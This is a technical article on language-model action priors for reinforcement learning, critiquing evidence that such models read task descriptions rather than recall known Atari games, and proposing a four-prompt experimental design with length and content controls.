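# Testing whether a language model reads the task or recalls the game when it suggests actions for reinforcement learning

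## How language models supply action priors, and why their source is in doubt

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It receives rewards for its actions and gradually chooses the actions that led to more reward more often. The method has produced strong players of Go and StarCraft II, but it usually needs a great many tries because the agent starts with no information about its task. Researchers have therefore begun to use large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, to suggest which actions are worth trying. The model bases its suggestions on a description of the task in words, and the agent tries the suggested actions more often.

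When a language model is asked about a well-known game, it may work out a sensible action from the description it is given, or it may repeat descriptions from its training text of how people play that game. When both methods lead to the same answer, as they often do, a good score on the game doesn't show which one the model used.

### Exploration and action priors

The standard formal picture of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s (the position of everything on the screen, say), picks an action a from a fixed set A, and receives a number, the reward r. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent wants a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with distant ones counting for less:

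G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can from then on. The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q with a neural network.

With perfect estimates of Q, the agent could always take the action with the highest value. Early in training the estimates are unreliable, and an agent that always followed them would repeat whatever first happened to work, so it has to explore. The most common method is ε-greedy exploration. In the version in *MaxInfoRL* (2024), with probability ε the agent draws an action uniformly at random from A, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q. It therefore takes that action with probability 1 − ε + ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and each other action with probability ε/|A|. Programmers often start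 with a large ε and lower it as learning proceeds (*ε-BMC*, 2020).

The uniform draw ensures that the agent tries every action. After t decisions it has tried each one on the order of εt/|A| times, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this fact to explain why the method succeeds. But the uniform draw is also very wasteful. In a road-crossing game, for example, a chicken starts at the bottom of the screen, twenty steps below the far pavement, and the agent has three actions: stay, up and down. It scores only on reaching the far side. At the start of training, ε is 1, so every action is random and ups and downs tend to cancel out. Even with no cars, the agent needs 630 steps on average to score its first point.

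An action prior replaces the uniform draw with a probability distribution over actions, fixed before or alongside learning, that makes the agent try some actions more often than others. With probability ε the agent draws from the prior p(a), and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q. If "up" has a prior of 0.8 and the other two actions have 0.1 each, the average wait for the first point falls from 630 steps to about 28. But the agent tries each action about εt·p(a) times, so an action with a tiny prior is rarely tried, and one with a prior of zero is never tried.

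The idea of an action prior predates its use with language models. *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies* (2017) attributes the poor performance of ε-greedy in that game partly to the lack of any weighting among the actions. *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (2021) describes a prior learned from earlier robot tasks and applied to a new one, where the agent explored only among actions whose prior exceeded a threshold. Adding an occasional completely random action, which could guard against a bad prior, lowered the success rate. The source of that prior was known, because the researchers had picked the earlier tasks themselves and held the new one out.

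### Getting a prior out of a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. There are three main ways to turn these probabilities into a distribution over actions.

One is to score the text of each action. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, write both the state and the legal actions as text. If an action a consists of the tokens a₁ … aₖ, the model's probability of producing it is the product

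P(a | s) = P(a₁ | s) × P(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × P(aₖ | s, a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

and the prior follows by

prior(a | s) = exp P(a | s) / Σ exp P(a′ | s),

where the sum runs over all legal actions a′.

Another is to let the model answer freely and then map the answer to an action. The model produces some output o, and a simple rule extracts an action from it. The prior probability of an action is the total probability of all the outputs that lead to it:

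prior(a | s) = Σ P(a | o) × P(o | s),

with the sum over outputs o. Nobody computes this sum in practice. The agent just samples an answer, or a handful.

Yan and colleagues compared the two methods on ALFWorld, a collection of text-based household tasks, such as putting a cellphone on an armchair, with up to 50 legal actions at a time. Qwen1.5-7B, a small open language model, won 19% of the pick-and-place games when its answers were sampled and mapped, and 0% when actions were scored.

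The 0% result may be due to the printed formula rather than to scoring as a method. The formula takes the exponential of a probability, whereas the usual softmax function takes the exponential of a log-probability. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and about 2.72, and the resulting prior is nearly uniform whatever probabilities the model assigns. An action with probability 1 gets a prior of only 23% when there are ten legal actions, and 5% when there are fifty. If the code follows the formula and the agent sampled from this prior, the agent was playing almost at random, which would explain the 0%.

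*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) scores actions in the more usual way, by averaging the log-probability over each action's tokens and applying the softmax to the averages. Averaging removes a bias against long names. If every token has probability one half, the raw product is 0.25 for a two-token action and 0.03 for a five-token one, but their average log-probabilities are equal.

The remaining way is to ask the model for the distribution itself. In *LLM-Explorer*, Hao, Song and colleagues (2025) do this with a table of probabilities that replaces the uniform draw. *SoftPipe* (2025) describes a related design for preparing data, in which a language model assigns a probability to each type of operation and each action inherits the probability of its type. Probabilities that a model writes as text in a table need not match those obtained by scoring the same actions.

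These methods also differ in how much information the model receives about the current state. In ALFWorld, it receives the state before every suggestion. Some designs for video games never give it the state, so they produce a state-free prior, which stays the same throughout an episode (one run of the game from start to end). For example, a state-free prior that favours "up" still favours it when a car is coming.

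### Combining the prior with learned values

In ε-greedy exploration the prior affects only the random moves. Yan and colleagues let it shape every move. Their algorithm DQN-Prior samples k candidate actions from the prior, usually five, and then picks among the candidates with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). The number α is a temperature: the smaller it is, the more the learned values decide. As k grows, the procedure approaches the policy

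π(a | s) ∝ p(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/α).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the language model as the prior and the learned values in place of the evidence. The same policy maximises the expected Q minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy differs from the prior.

Suppose the prior is 0.8 for up and 0.2 for down, and the agent has learned that down is better by one point. With α = 1, the agent still goes up 60% of the time. With α = 0.1, it goes down more than 99.9% of the time. The agent can therefore learn to override a bad prior, provided the better action is among the sampled candidates. With five samples, an action whose prior is 0.02 is left out about 90% of the time.

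The gains were still large, so a prior can evidently help a great deal even when it plays badly on its own. On the ALFWorld pick-and-place tasks used for training, success rose from 19% for the language model alone to 62% with five candidates and learned values. On tasks kept out of training, it rose from 4% to 38%. In a text version of the cooking game Overcooked, a learner trained on stored examples could deliver a salad after about 1,000 examples with the prior, but not after about 12,000 without it.

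PriorZero (2026) uses such a prior in a new place, the starting point of a search. The agent learns a model of the game and searches ahead with it, and the language model influences only that starting point, where its distribution over actions and the agent's own policy are weighted equally. Xiong and colleagues give an example from the text adventure *Detective* in which the agent keeps walking in and out of a closet to the north. The language model gave "west" a probability of 0.95, while the agent's own policy gave "north" 0.59 and "west" 0.24. The mixture comes to about 0.60 for west and 0.31 for north, enough to turn the search away from the closet. In single training runs on two games, the agent with a frozen language model gained early and then levelled off, while the full method, which also trains the language model on the game, kept improving.

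*LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026) trains an action predictor on top of Llama 2 7B with expert demonstrations, then penalises the learning agent for departing from the predictions. Average success rose from 15.1% to 27.2% on CLEVR-Robot, a simulated ball-moving task, and from 2.7% to 15.2% on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The improvement was clearest on tasks that the demonstrations covered. With the much smaller TinyLlama as the base, results were sometimes worse than learning with no prior. In *LaGO*, the prior comes from the demonstrations as well as from whatever the language model learned in its original training.

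### Reading, recall and recognition

In the chicken example, suppose a language model receives a task description, the prompt text that gives the setting, actions, rewards, ending conditions and goal. The task is to move a chicken across a busy road from the bottom of the screen to the top. Action 0 stays put, action 1 moves up, and action 2 moves down. Each crossing earns a point, and the game ends after a fixed time. The model outputs a probability of 0.8 for action 1.

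The language model may have arrived at its action suggestions by reading the task description. Reading here means producing an action distribution that depends on what the description says and changes correctly when the description changes. For example, a model that reads that the goal is at the top and that action 1 moves up can infer that action 1 should be tried more often. Reading may also draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that cars are dangerous to chickens.

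The model may instead have relied on recall, which means producing an action distribution from training data about a particular known game. The description fits *Freeway*, an Atari game from 1981, where the obvious advice is to keep moving up.

Recognition means identifying which known game a prompt describes, whether or not the prompt names it. A model can recognise *Freeway* and still take its answer from the description, so evidence of recognition is not by itself evidence of recall.

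On the ordinary game, the agent waits 28 steps for its first point wherever the 0.8 came from. If action 1 instead moves down and action 2 moves up, and the description is changed to match, a model that reads the description will move its 0.8 to action 2. A model that recalls the usual control numbers will leave it on action 1, and the agent will then press down eight times out of ten. The average wait for a first crossing becomes roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ steps, so the agent in practice never scores and has nothing to learn from, while uniform exploration would still get across in 630 steps.

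*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) noted that a correct prior can speed up learning and an incorrect one can hinder it, and advised choosing a prior that represents "all of our prior knowledge, but nothing more". That advice is hard to follow with a language model, since nobody has a list of what its prior contains. This uncertainty matters most for new tasks, where help would be most welcome. People have already written down how to play the famous games, but a new task has no such literature. If a prior did well on *Freeway* through recall, that gives little reason to expect it to help on a new task.

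A model can also combine reading and recall in a single answer. It might recall that going up wins *Freeway*, then find the number for up in the action list, the part of the task description that defines each action number. After the swap it would correctly answer 2, even though its strategy came from memory.

It is hard to tell from published examples whether a model is reading the prompt or recalling the game. PriorZero's prompt does not name the game, but it contains the game's own text, which a model could recognise. In the closet example, the prompt shows the repeated visits and mentions more hallway to the west, so the model could have reached its answer either by reading the prompt or by remembering a walkthrough.

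In an odder ALFWorld example, Yan and colleagues print a prompt that asks the model to put a cellphone on an armchair and lists ten allowed actions. One of the model's answers was "take cd 2 from sidetable 2". The list contains no action for taking anything. The prompt mentions the side table but not a CD, so the CD came from somewhere else.

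## The Atari experiment that compared game names with full descriptions

In LLM-Explorer, a language model writes out a table of action probabilities. To test where those probabilities come from, Hao and colleagues removed the task description from the prompt, kept the game's name, and trained the agent again. The agent scored lower, and they concluded that the model had been working from the description, because a model that had memorised how to play each game should have needed only the name.

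The conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because the description contained the action list. A model that recalled how to play would still have done worse without that list, because it would have had no way to tell which number meant "up". The score differences were also very small in two of the three games tested, and some of the standard prompts named the game when they weren't supposed to.

### How LLM-Explorer works

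LLM-Explorer changes only how DQN chooses its exploratory moves, which DQN normally draws uniformly at random. During training, the program sends a language model a sample of the agent's actions and the episode's reward. The model returns a new probability for each action, and the agent uses these probabilities for its exploratory moves until the next update.

Each update calls the model twice. The first prompt contains the task description, the sampled actions and the episode's reward, and the model summarises how the agent's learning is going. In the second call, the model turns that summary into a probability distribution over the actions. Hao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model OpenAI released in July 2024, for both calls.

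Two cases from *Freeway*, the road-crossing game, illustrate the process. In one, the agent had spent much of its time standing still. The first call returned a comment that the agent was too cautious and had no clear direction, and the second returned a distribution that favoured moving up and down. In the other case, the agent had mostly moved up, and the model's distribution favoured "up" even more, with a small share of "down" so that the agent could adjust its position to the traffic.

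The model receives the agent's actions and score but not the positions of the cars, so between updates its distribution over actions is a prior that doesn't depend on the game state. This undermines the reasoning in the second case, because a small probability of "down" can help the agent dodge cars only by luck.

Two settings control the flow of information. M is how densely the program samples the agent's actions, and K is the interval between updates. The main runs used M = 100 and K = 1. The exploration rate ε started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.99999 at each step until it reached 0.1, which takes about 230,000 steps. It is still about one half after 69,000 steps, so for a long stretch of training a large share of the moves come from the model's distribution, which can therefore change the score directly.

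### Results on fifteen games

Hao and colleagues presented LLM-Explorer as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Their largest test covers fifteen Atari games, with three training runs per game. To compare games with very different scoring systems, they use the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

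Random play gets 0% on this scale and an average human player gets 100%.

DQN alone averaged 14.27% across the fifteen games, and DQN with LLM-Explorer averaged 19.59%. The headline improvement of 37% is relative to DQN's average. Scores rose in thirteen games and fell slightly in *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*.

*Freeway* accounts for 65% of the total gain. Its score rose from 17.75% to 69.71%, or from about 5 crossings per game to about 21. The average over the other fourteen games rose from 14.0% to 16.0%, a relative improvement of 14%. *Freeway* is also the game where the best simple advice is a single word, which a model could easily have remembered or worked out.

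### The name-only runs

The name-only prompt first appears in a comparison of performance and cost. Each update uses tokens, which cost money, so Hao and colleagues tested which parts of the system they could drop. One variant merged the two calls into one and kept the description. The other kept both calls but gave the models only the environment's name instead of the description. They ran both on *Alien*, *Freeway* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. Their conference slides still present this as a cost comparison, in which the full workflow performs best and a simpler one saves computation while keeping some of the benefit.

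On *Freeway*, the name-only prompt did better than plain DQN but worse than the full prompt. The results for the other two games are below, with conversions to game points.

| Condition | *Alien*, human-normalised | *Alien*, game points | *Ms. Pac-Man*, human-normalised | *Ms. Pac-Man*, game points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | 0.26% | 245 | 1.56% | 411 |
| Name-only prompt | 0.38% | about 254 | 1.89% | about 433 |
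| Full prompt | 0.59% | 268 | 2.75% | 490 |

The name-only prompt gave part of the full prompt's benefit. In *Alien*, it added 0.12 percentage points to DQN's score, 36% of the 0.33 points the full prompt added. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, it added 0.33 points, 28% of the full prompt's 1.19.

These fractions make the differences look bigger than they are. Based on the published pairs of scores, one percentage point is worth about 69 game points in *Alien* and 66 in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The full prompt therefore beats the name-only prompt by about 14 points in *Alien* and 57 in *Ms. Pac-Man*, or about six pellets at 10 points each. The human reference score is around 7,000 points in both games.

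None of these agents played *Alien* much better than chance. Random play scores about 228 points, DQN alone scored 245, and the full version of LLM-Explorer scored 268. The published improvement of 127% for this game is a rise from 0.26% to 0.59%, or 23 points.

### How large a fall has to be before it means something

Hao and colleagues also varied settings unrelated to the description, and these runs give a sense of how much the scores vary even when the description stays the same. All runs in the next table used GPT-4o mini, and all except the name-only runs kept the task description.

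| Variant | *Alien* | *Ms. Pac-Man* |
|---|---|---|
| Full design (M = 100, K = 1) | 0.59% | 2.75% |
| Name-only prompt | 0.38% | 1.89% |
| One call in place of two | 0.51% | 2.32% |
| Half as many sampled actions (M = 50) | 0.51% | 2.22% |
| Twice as many sampled actions (M = 200) | 0.83% | 2.24% |
| Longer interval between updates (K = 2) | 0.38% | 2.07% |

In *Alien*, doubling the interval between updates (K = 2) lowered the score to 0.38%, the same score as when the whole description was removed. A drop of this size therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped understanding the game. Doubling the number of sampled actions raised the score by even more than these changes lowered it.

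The case is a little stronger in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the name-only score is the lowest in the table. But the full design's 2.75% is the highest of the ten scores that Hao and colleagues report for LLM-Explorer on this game, across all settings and language models. If its three runs were lucky, every variation on the design would look harmful, including removing the description. The four other variants in the table average 2.21%, and the name-only prompt scores about 21 game points below that average.

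The fall may still be real, since it occurred in all three games, as one would expect if the description helps. But with three runs per condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and in *Alien* it could easily be zero.

### The argument that the model understood the tasks

In an appendix, Hao and colleagues ask whether the model understands the tasks or has "merely memorized which actions work well in each environment". They give two reasons to believe that it understands them. First, scores fall when the prompt gives only the game's name. Second, LLM-Explorer also helps in games like *Ms. Pac-Man*, which in their view have no well-known, briefly stated strategy for the model to recall.

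If the model had memorised which actions work in each game, it should have done better with the name-only prompt than with the standard prompt. The standard prompt is supposed to leave out the game's name, so the model would first have to identify the game from its description. But the model did worse with the name alone.

The comparison works only if a model that remembers the game needs nothing more than its name. But the model must turn a strategy such as "keep moving up" into probabilities for numbered actions before the program can use it. The task description for *Freeway* says that 0 is no operation, 1 is up and 2 is down. The name-only prompt omits this numbering along with the rest of the description.

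The numbers are hard to guess, because they differ from game to game. These are the ones in the published prompts for four of the games:

| Game | Up | Right | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *Freeway* | 1 | none | none | 2 |
| *Pong* | 2 | none | none | 3 |

*Alien* has a fire button, which is action 1 and raises the number of each direction by one. Seven of the fifteen games use the same list of eighteen actions, so a model that has seen a lot of Atari code might well treat 2 as up. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, that model's numbers for up, right and left would move the player right, left and down. In *Freeway*, its number for up would move the player backwards.

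Suppose a model remembers that the way to win *Freeway* is to keep moving up, but doesn't know whether action 1 or action 2 means up. For each episode, it picks one of the two at random and gives it a probability of 0.8. As in the earlier example without cars, the agent soon makes its first crossing if the guess is right, and in practice never does if it is wrong. The agent therefore scores in about half of its early episodes, whereas with the action list it would score in all of them. Removing the description halves the early score even though the model took its whole strategy from memory.

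The main confound in the experiment is that the score could have fallen for either of two reasons. The model may have needed the description to work out a strategy, or it may have already known the strategy and needed the description to learn which buttons to use.

Either way, if the fall is real, the model was using something in the description. That counts against the crudest kind of recall, in which the model ignores the description and repeats a memorised list of probabilities for actions 0, 1 and 2. Looking up the number for "up" counts as reading, though it is easy. But Hao and colleagues want a stronger conclusion, that the model "genuinely understands the task's characteristics" and can therefore help with new tasks. A model that remembers strategies and looks up the controls would have no strategy to remember in a new task. None of the tasks in the experiments was new. The fifteen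 Atari games are all old commercial titles, and the simulated robots are standard test problems.

### What the name-only prompt still contained

The score with the name-only prompt was higher than that of plain DQN. This improvement may reflect recall, because if the model had only the name to go on, the gain must have come from what it knew about the game.

In the name-only version, the model seems to have received more than the game's name. In the appendix, Hao and colleagues describe a prompt that includes only the task name, but in their main account they say that they kept the two-call design and withheld the task description. The first call summarises the agent's behaviour, so it presumably still received the sampled actions and the reward. The token counts fit the main account. On *Freeway*, where every game lasts the same time, the full prompt used about 220,000 input tokens over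 training and the name-only version used about 164,000, or three quarters as many.

A model can use past actions and rewards to suggest better actions even if it knows nothing about the game. If an episode with many uses of action 1 scores well, the model can recommend action 1 more often, and if an episode full of action 2 scores nothing, it can suggest something else. The information then comes from the agent's own experience rather than from reading the task or recalling the game. This strategy would work best in *Freeway*, where the three actions have very different effects and the score depends heavily on one of them.

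Knowing a general convention of Atari programming could also help a model. In all fifteen published action lists, 0 means no operation. A model that knows this can keep the agent moving in any game by giving 0 a low probability, without remembering anything about that particular game.

The sampled actions might also have weakened the confound. If the program wrote them as words, such as "move up", they could have shown which moves were available, though the model would still have had to match the words to positions in its answer. The numbered action lists suggest that the program wrote them as numbers instead. In that case, the largest number would have indicated roughly how many actions there were, but not what any of them did.

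### Names that stayed in the standard prompts

The argument also works only if the standard prompt hides the game's name, so that the name-only prompt makes recognition easier. Hao and colleagues say their descriptions omit the name, but at least three of the published descriptions include it. In the prompt for *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent "controls Ms. Pacman". The prompt for *Q\*bert* introduces "Qbert, a character navigating through a pyramid of cubes", and the one for *James Bond* has the agent controlling James Bond.

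*Ms. Pac-Man* is one of the three games in the name-only test, and its score fell more clearly than that of the other game whose scores appear above. The experiment compared a prompt containing only the game's name with one containing the name and the description. A model that relies on remembered strategies can recognise the game equally well from either prompt, but only the longer one includes the meaning of the numbers. Such a model should therefore do worse with the name alone, as happened here.

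Other descriptions reveal the game without naming it. The *Breakout* description mentions a paddle, a ball and bricks worth 7 points if red or orange, 4 if yellow or green, and 1 if aqua or blue. The *Bank Heist* description mentions a character "involved in a bank heist". Anyone who knows these games would recognise them, and a language model trained on a large part of the internet probably would too.

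The *Alien* prompt suits the argument better. It describes an astronaut in "a dangerous alien world" who fights aliens and collects power-ups, which could fit many games. The name therefore adds information, and a model that relied on memory might have gained from it. But the full prompt's lead in *Alien* is only 14 points, and the K = 2 run with the description lost just as much.

*Freeway* doesn't have the naming problem, because its prompt describes a character crossing a busy highway and doesn't even mention a chicken. The gap between plain DQN and the full prompt is also far larger than in the other two games, at about 15 crossings. But *Freeway* has only two directions, and one is nearly always right, so losing the action list does more damage there than in the other two games.

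### Descriptions of the wrong game

A description can help a model that reads only if it is accurate. Some of the published ones are not.

In the *Alien* prompt, the agent gets 50 points for defeating an alien and 100 for clearing a level, and loses 50 points for taking damage and 100 for losing a life. The Atari game has no such penalties, and an agent that is caught loses a life but keeps its score. This fits the results of an agent that plays at random, which loses all its lives and still finishes with about 228 points. That would be very hard if it lost 100 points with each life. The prompt also leaves out the main activity of the game, running through a maze and destroying the eggs along its corridors.

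The *Amidar* prompt has similar errors. It lists penalties of 50 points each time an enemy catches the agent and 5 points for standing around too long. In the real game the score only goes up. Random play averages five or six points, and that average would be unlikely to stay above zero if every capture took away 50.

These mistakes make it less clear that the description supplied the strategy. A model following the *Alien* prompt would focus on combat and give the firing actions a high probability, whereas a model using what it had learned about the actual game would send the agent along the corridors to collect eggs. If the full prompt did help in *Alien*, it helped despite describing the scoring incorrectly. Perhaps the action list was the useful part, or perhaps keeping the agent moving was enough. The published scores can't distinguish these possibilities.

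The oddest error is in the descriptions for MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which Hao and colleagues tested LLM-Explorer on walking and running robots. The text printed under the name HalfCheetah describes a different standard robot, called Ant. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with six joints, but the text describes a three-dimensional robot with four legs and eight joints, and it lists a numbered motor for each joint, starting with the back right hip.

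The appendix describes HalfCheetah as having eight joints when it has six. This may be a copying mistake, in which case the model received a correct description and the error doesn't affect the results. If the model did receive the printed text, any benefit on HalfCheetah would have come from something other than an accurate reading of the task.

### Why the larger model's worse scores settle nothing

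Hao and colleagues also ran the full prompt with other language models. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini in all three games, scoring 0.31% against 0.59% in *Alien*, 67.27% against 69.71% in *Freeway*, and 1.63% against 2.75% in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

This result doesn't help decide whether LLM-Explorer relies on recall or on reading the description. A larger model usually remembers more of its training data and is usually also better at following a description, so GPT-4o should have done better in either case, but it did not.

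Hao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may commit too strongly to particular actions and leave too little randomness for exploration. This is plausible for a state-free prior. In a maze, an agent that goes left nine times out of ten will spend most of its time against a wall, even if going left made sense at the start. But overconfidence wouldn't show whether the model was recalling the game or reading the description, because it can be overconfident about either. Testing the suggestion would require the probabilities each model produced, which the final scores don't include.

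The other models' scores show no clear pattern with size either. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model, scored higher than GPT-4o mini in *Alien* (0.67%) but lower in *Ms. Pac-Man* (1.88%). GPT-3.5 scored 1.53% in *Ms. Pac-Man*, slightly below the 1.56% that DQN scored without a language model. GPT-4o mini is now more than two years old, but nobody appears to have published results of the name-only test on a newer model.

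The comparison between models exposes a problem with using scores to measure understanding. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, GPT-4o mini scored 1.89% with only the game's name, while GPT-4o scored 1.63% with a full paragraph describing the maze, pellets, ghosts and controls. The smaller model is unlikely to have understood the game better from its name than the larger one did from the description, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better grasp of the task.

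## Prompts with the name, the description, both or neither

To measure how much a game's name and its description each contribute to an action prior, a researcher needs four prompts: one with both, one with only the description, one with only the name, and one with neither. Hao and colleagues tried to compare the description alone with the name alone, but their name-only prompt also left out the action list. Every prompt in the design below keeps the action list, so "description" in this section means the rest of the task description: the setting, rewards, ending conditions and goal.

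For *Freeway*, the prompt with neither would contain the action meanings (0 stays put, 1 moves up and 2 moves down), some recent play and a request for a probability for each action. The name-only prompt would add the word "Freeway". The description-only prompt would instead add that a character is trying to cross a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. Nobody appears to have published results from all four prompts for an action prior.

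### What the four prompts must share

Every prompt includes the action list, so a model that recalls a strategy can always match it to the right action number. Words like "fire" in the list hint at the kind of game, but the hint is the same in all four prompts.

The output format needs the same care, because even small differences in labelling can matter. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) describes significant drops on multiple-choice tests when only the style of the answer labels changed. In Hao and colleagues' prompts, the example answer numbers the actions from 1, while the action lists start at 0. This mismatch is detectable only when the prompt includes the list.

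Play history is harder to hold constant. In LLM-Explorer, the history comes from the agent in training, which the model's earlier suggestions have influenced. If the description-only prompt leads to better advice at the first update, the agent plays better, and the next prompt includes a history of more successful play. After a few updates, the four prompts contain different histories. The simplest solution is to record some episodes in advance, from an agent that explores uniformly, and put the same episodes into all four prompts.

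The description also has to leave out the game's name, which appeared in at least three of Hao and colleagues' descriptions. The researcher should decide beforehand how to handle unusable answers, since a prompt with neither name nor description may produce them. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) scored each invalid answer to an incomplete exam question as a random guess. The equivalent for games is to replace each invalid answer with a uniform distribution over actions and report how often this happened.

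### Controls for length and for wrong content

Removing a description shortens the prompt, and length alone can affect a language model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), performance fell when the researchers padded prompts with blank space, which contains nothing to distract the model. Newer results suggest that added length matters little at the scale of a game description (about 160 words for *Freeway*). *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports similar success rates when irrelevant text lengthened each item from about 136 to 326 tokens.

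The type of padding seems to matter more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, scored 59.1% on a broad multiple-choice exam without padding, 57.5% with neutral text filling the prompt to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% with blank space instead of text. A length control for games should therefore use ordinary sentences on an unrelated subject, as many as the description had.

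A better reason to include irrelevant text comes from *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), which gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. Each prompt also contained a proper instruction, a misleading one, an irrelevant sentence or nothing extra. One irrelevant sentence warned that boiling bonito flakes too long makes the stock too strong. When the models were given some solved examples, they learned as fast with irrelevant sentences as with real instructions, and most did far worse with nothing extra. Comparing only real instructions with no instructions would have suggested that the models were using what the instructions meant.

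Those models are now old, and even among them, T0++, which had the most instruction training, did better with proper instructions when it had no examples. Current models respond strongly to what an instruction says, even when it is wrong. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), five coding models did worse when given an incorrect diagnosis of a bug than when they had to diagnose it themselves. When asked separately, the same models mostly recognised that the diagnosis was wrong. A wrong game description could likewise damage an action prior even if the model can recognise that the description is wrong. That damage would show that the model responds to descriptions, but not that the correct description had been helping.

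Another control keeps the language of games but makes the facts wrong by shuffling sentences among the descriptions of all the games in the test. *Freeway* might get its reward sentence from *Breakout* and its goal from *Alien*. The model still receives exactly the same sentences over the whole set. If scores stay high, the benefit came from having some game-like text. For example, any description of an action game might discourage a model from recommending that the agent stand still.

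*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) is an early precedent. Their program learned to play Freeciv, a strategy game, with help from the manual for *Civilization II*. It won 53.7% of games within 100 steps, while a similar program without any text won 26.1%. With the manual's words in random order, it still won 40.3%, so about half of the gain remained. Branavan and colleagues included the scrambled manual because their network had more internal units when it received text, which could help whether or not the text made sense.

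A pretrained language model stays the same size when the prompt gets longer, so that explanation wouldn't apply to it. Scrambling is still useful because it keeps words such as "cross" and "road" but destroys most of the statements about what earns points.

The last control prompt gives the game a wrong name, for example by describing *Freeway* accurately but calling it *Pong*. In *Pong*, the paddle has to follow the ball up and down, so a model that relied on the name would divide its probability fairly evenly between those two actions. A made-up name is worth testing too, in case having any title changes the answer.

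### What each source of the prior predicts

The model's suggestions could come from five sources, which would produce different patterns across the four prompts. In the table, "good" means the prior favours helpful actions, and "poor" means it does no better than a prior based on the action list alone. Each row assumes that only one source is involved.

| Source of the prior | Both | Description only | Name only | Neither |
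|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall triggered by the name | good | poor | good | poor |
| Recall triggered by a recognisable description | good | good | poor | poor |
| Everyday word knowledge | good | good | depends on the name | poor |
| Inference from the stated rules | good | good | poor | poor |
| Reaction to the reward history | same | same | same | same |

To anyone with everyday word knowledge, "cross the road" suggests moving forward, even if they have never heard of the game. The name *Crazy Climber* similarly suggests going up, so a model could produce a good prior from that name without recalling the game.

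Recall from the description and inference from the rules have identical rows. In practice, a model that recognises a game from its description would probably also recognise it from its name, which would make the name-only prompt good as well. The controls add some more information:

| Source of the prior | Right description, wrong name | Irrelevant text, no name | Other games' sentences, no name |
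|---|---|---|---|
| Recall triggered by the name | follows the wrong game | poor | poor |
| Recall triggered by a recognisable description | good | poor | may follow another game |
| Everyday word knowledge | good, unless the name misleads | poor | follows the wrong words |
| Inference from the stated rules | good | poor | follows the wrong rules |
| Reaction to the reward history | same | same | same |

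None of these conditions cleanly distinguishes between recognising *Freeway* from its description and working out what the description implies. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to disguise the game or change its rules.

The reward history needs a separate test, because agents can learn from experience without readable text. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) trained agents on twelve text adventures, then repeated the training with every observation and command replaced by a meaningless code. The agents given codes learned which ones led to points, and their average final score was 25% of the maximum, compared with 21% for agents given the real text. In *Detective*, the game with the closet, both scored 290 out of 360.

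A language model could do something similar with the actions and rewards in its prompt, though it sees far fewer of them. If it did this well enough, all four prompts would give good priors and the differences between them would shrink. Running the four prompts once with the play history and once without it would show how much the history contributes.

### Two invented results

Suppose a researcher runs the four prompts and scores each prior from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more helpful ones. Here are two possible results:

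| | Both | Description only | Name only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Second result | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

In the first result, adding the description raises the score by 7 points, from 2 to 9 without the name and from 3 to 10 with it. Adding the name raises the score by 1 point, with or without the description.

In the second result, the score is 2 with neither input, 9 with either the name or the description alone, and 10 with both. Someone who removed only one input at a time from the full prompt would see the score fall by 1 point each time and might decide that neither input mattered much, although removing both lowers it by 8 points.

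One number captures the difference:

interaction = both − description only − name only + neither

The interaction is 10 − 9 − 3 + 2 = 0 in the first result, so the effects of the two inputs add up. In the second it is 10 − 9 − 9 + 2 = −6, so the inputs largely replace each other. The interaction is noisier than the individual scores. If each score is an independent average with a standard error of 1 point, the interaction has a standard error of 2 points, so an experiment with three runs per prompt could easily miss a moderate overlap.

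The second result would fit a model that recalls the game from either cue. It would fit equally well if the model recalls the game when given only the name but reads the rules when given the description. The four scores don't show whether a model given both recalls the game or reads the rules.

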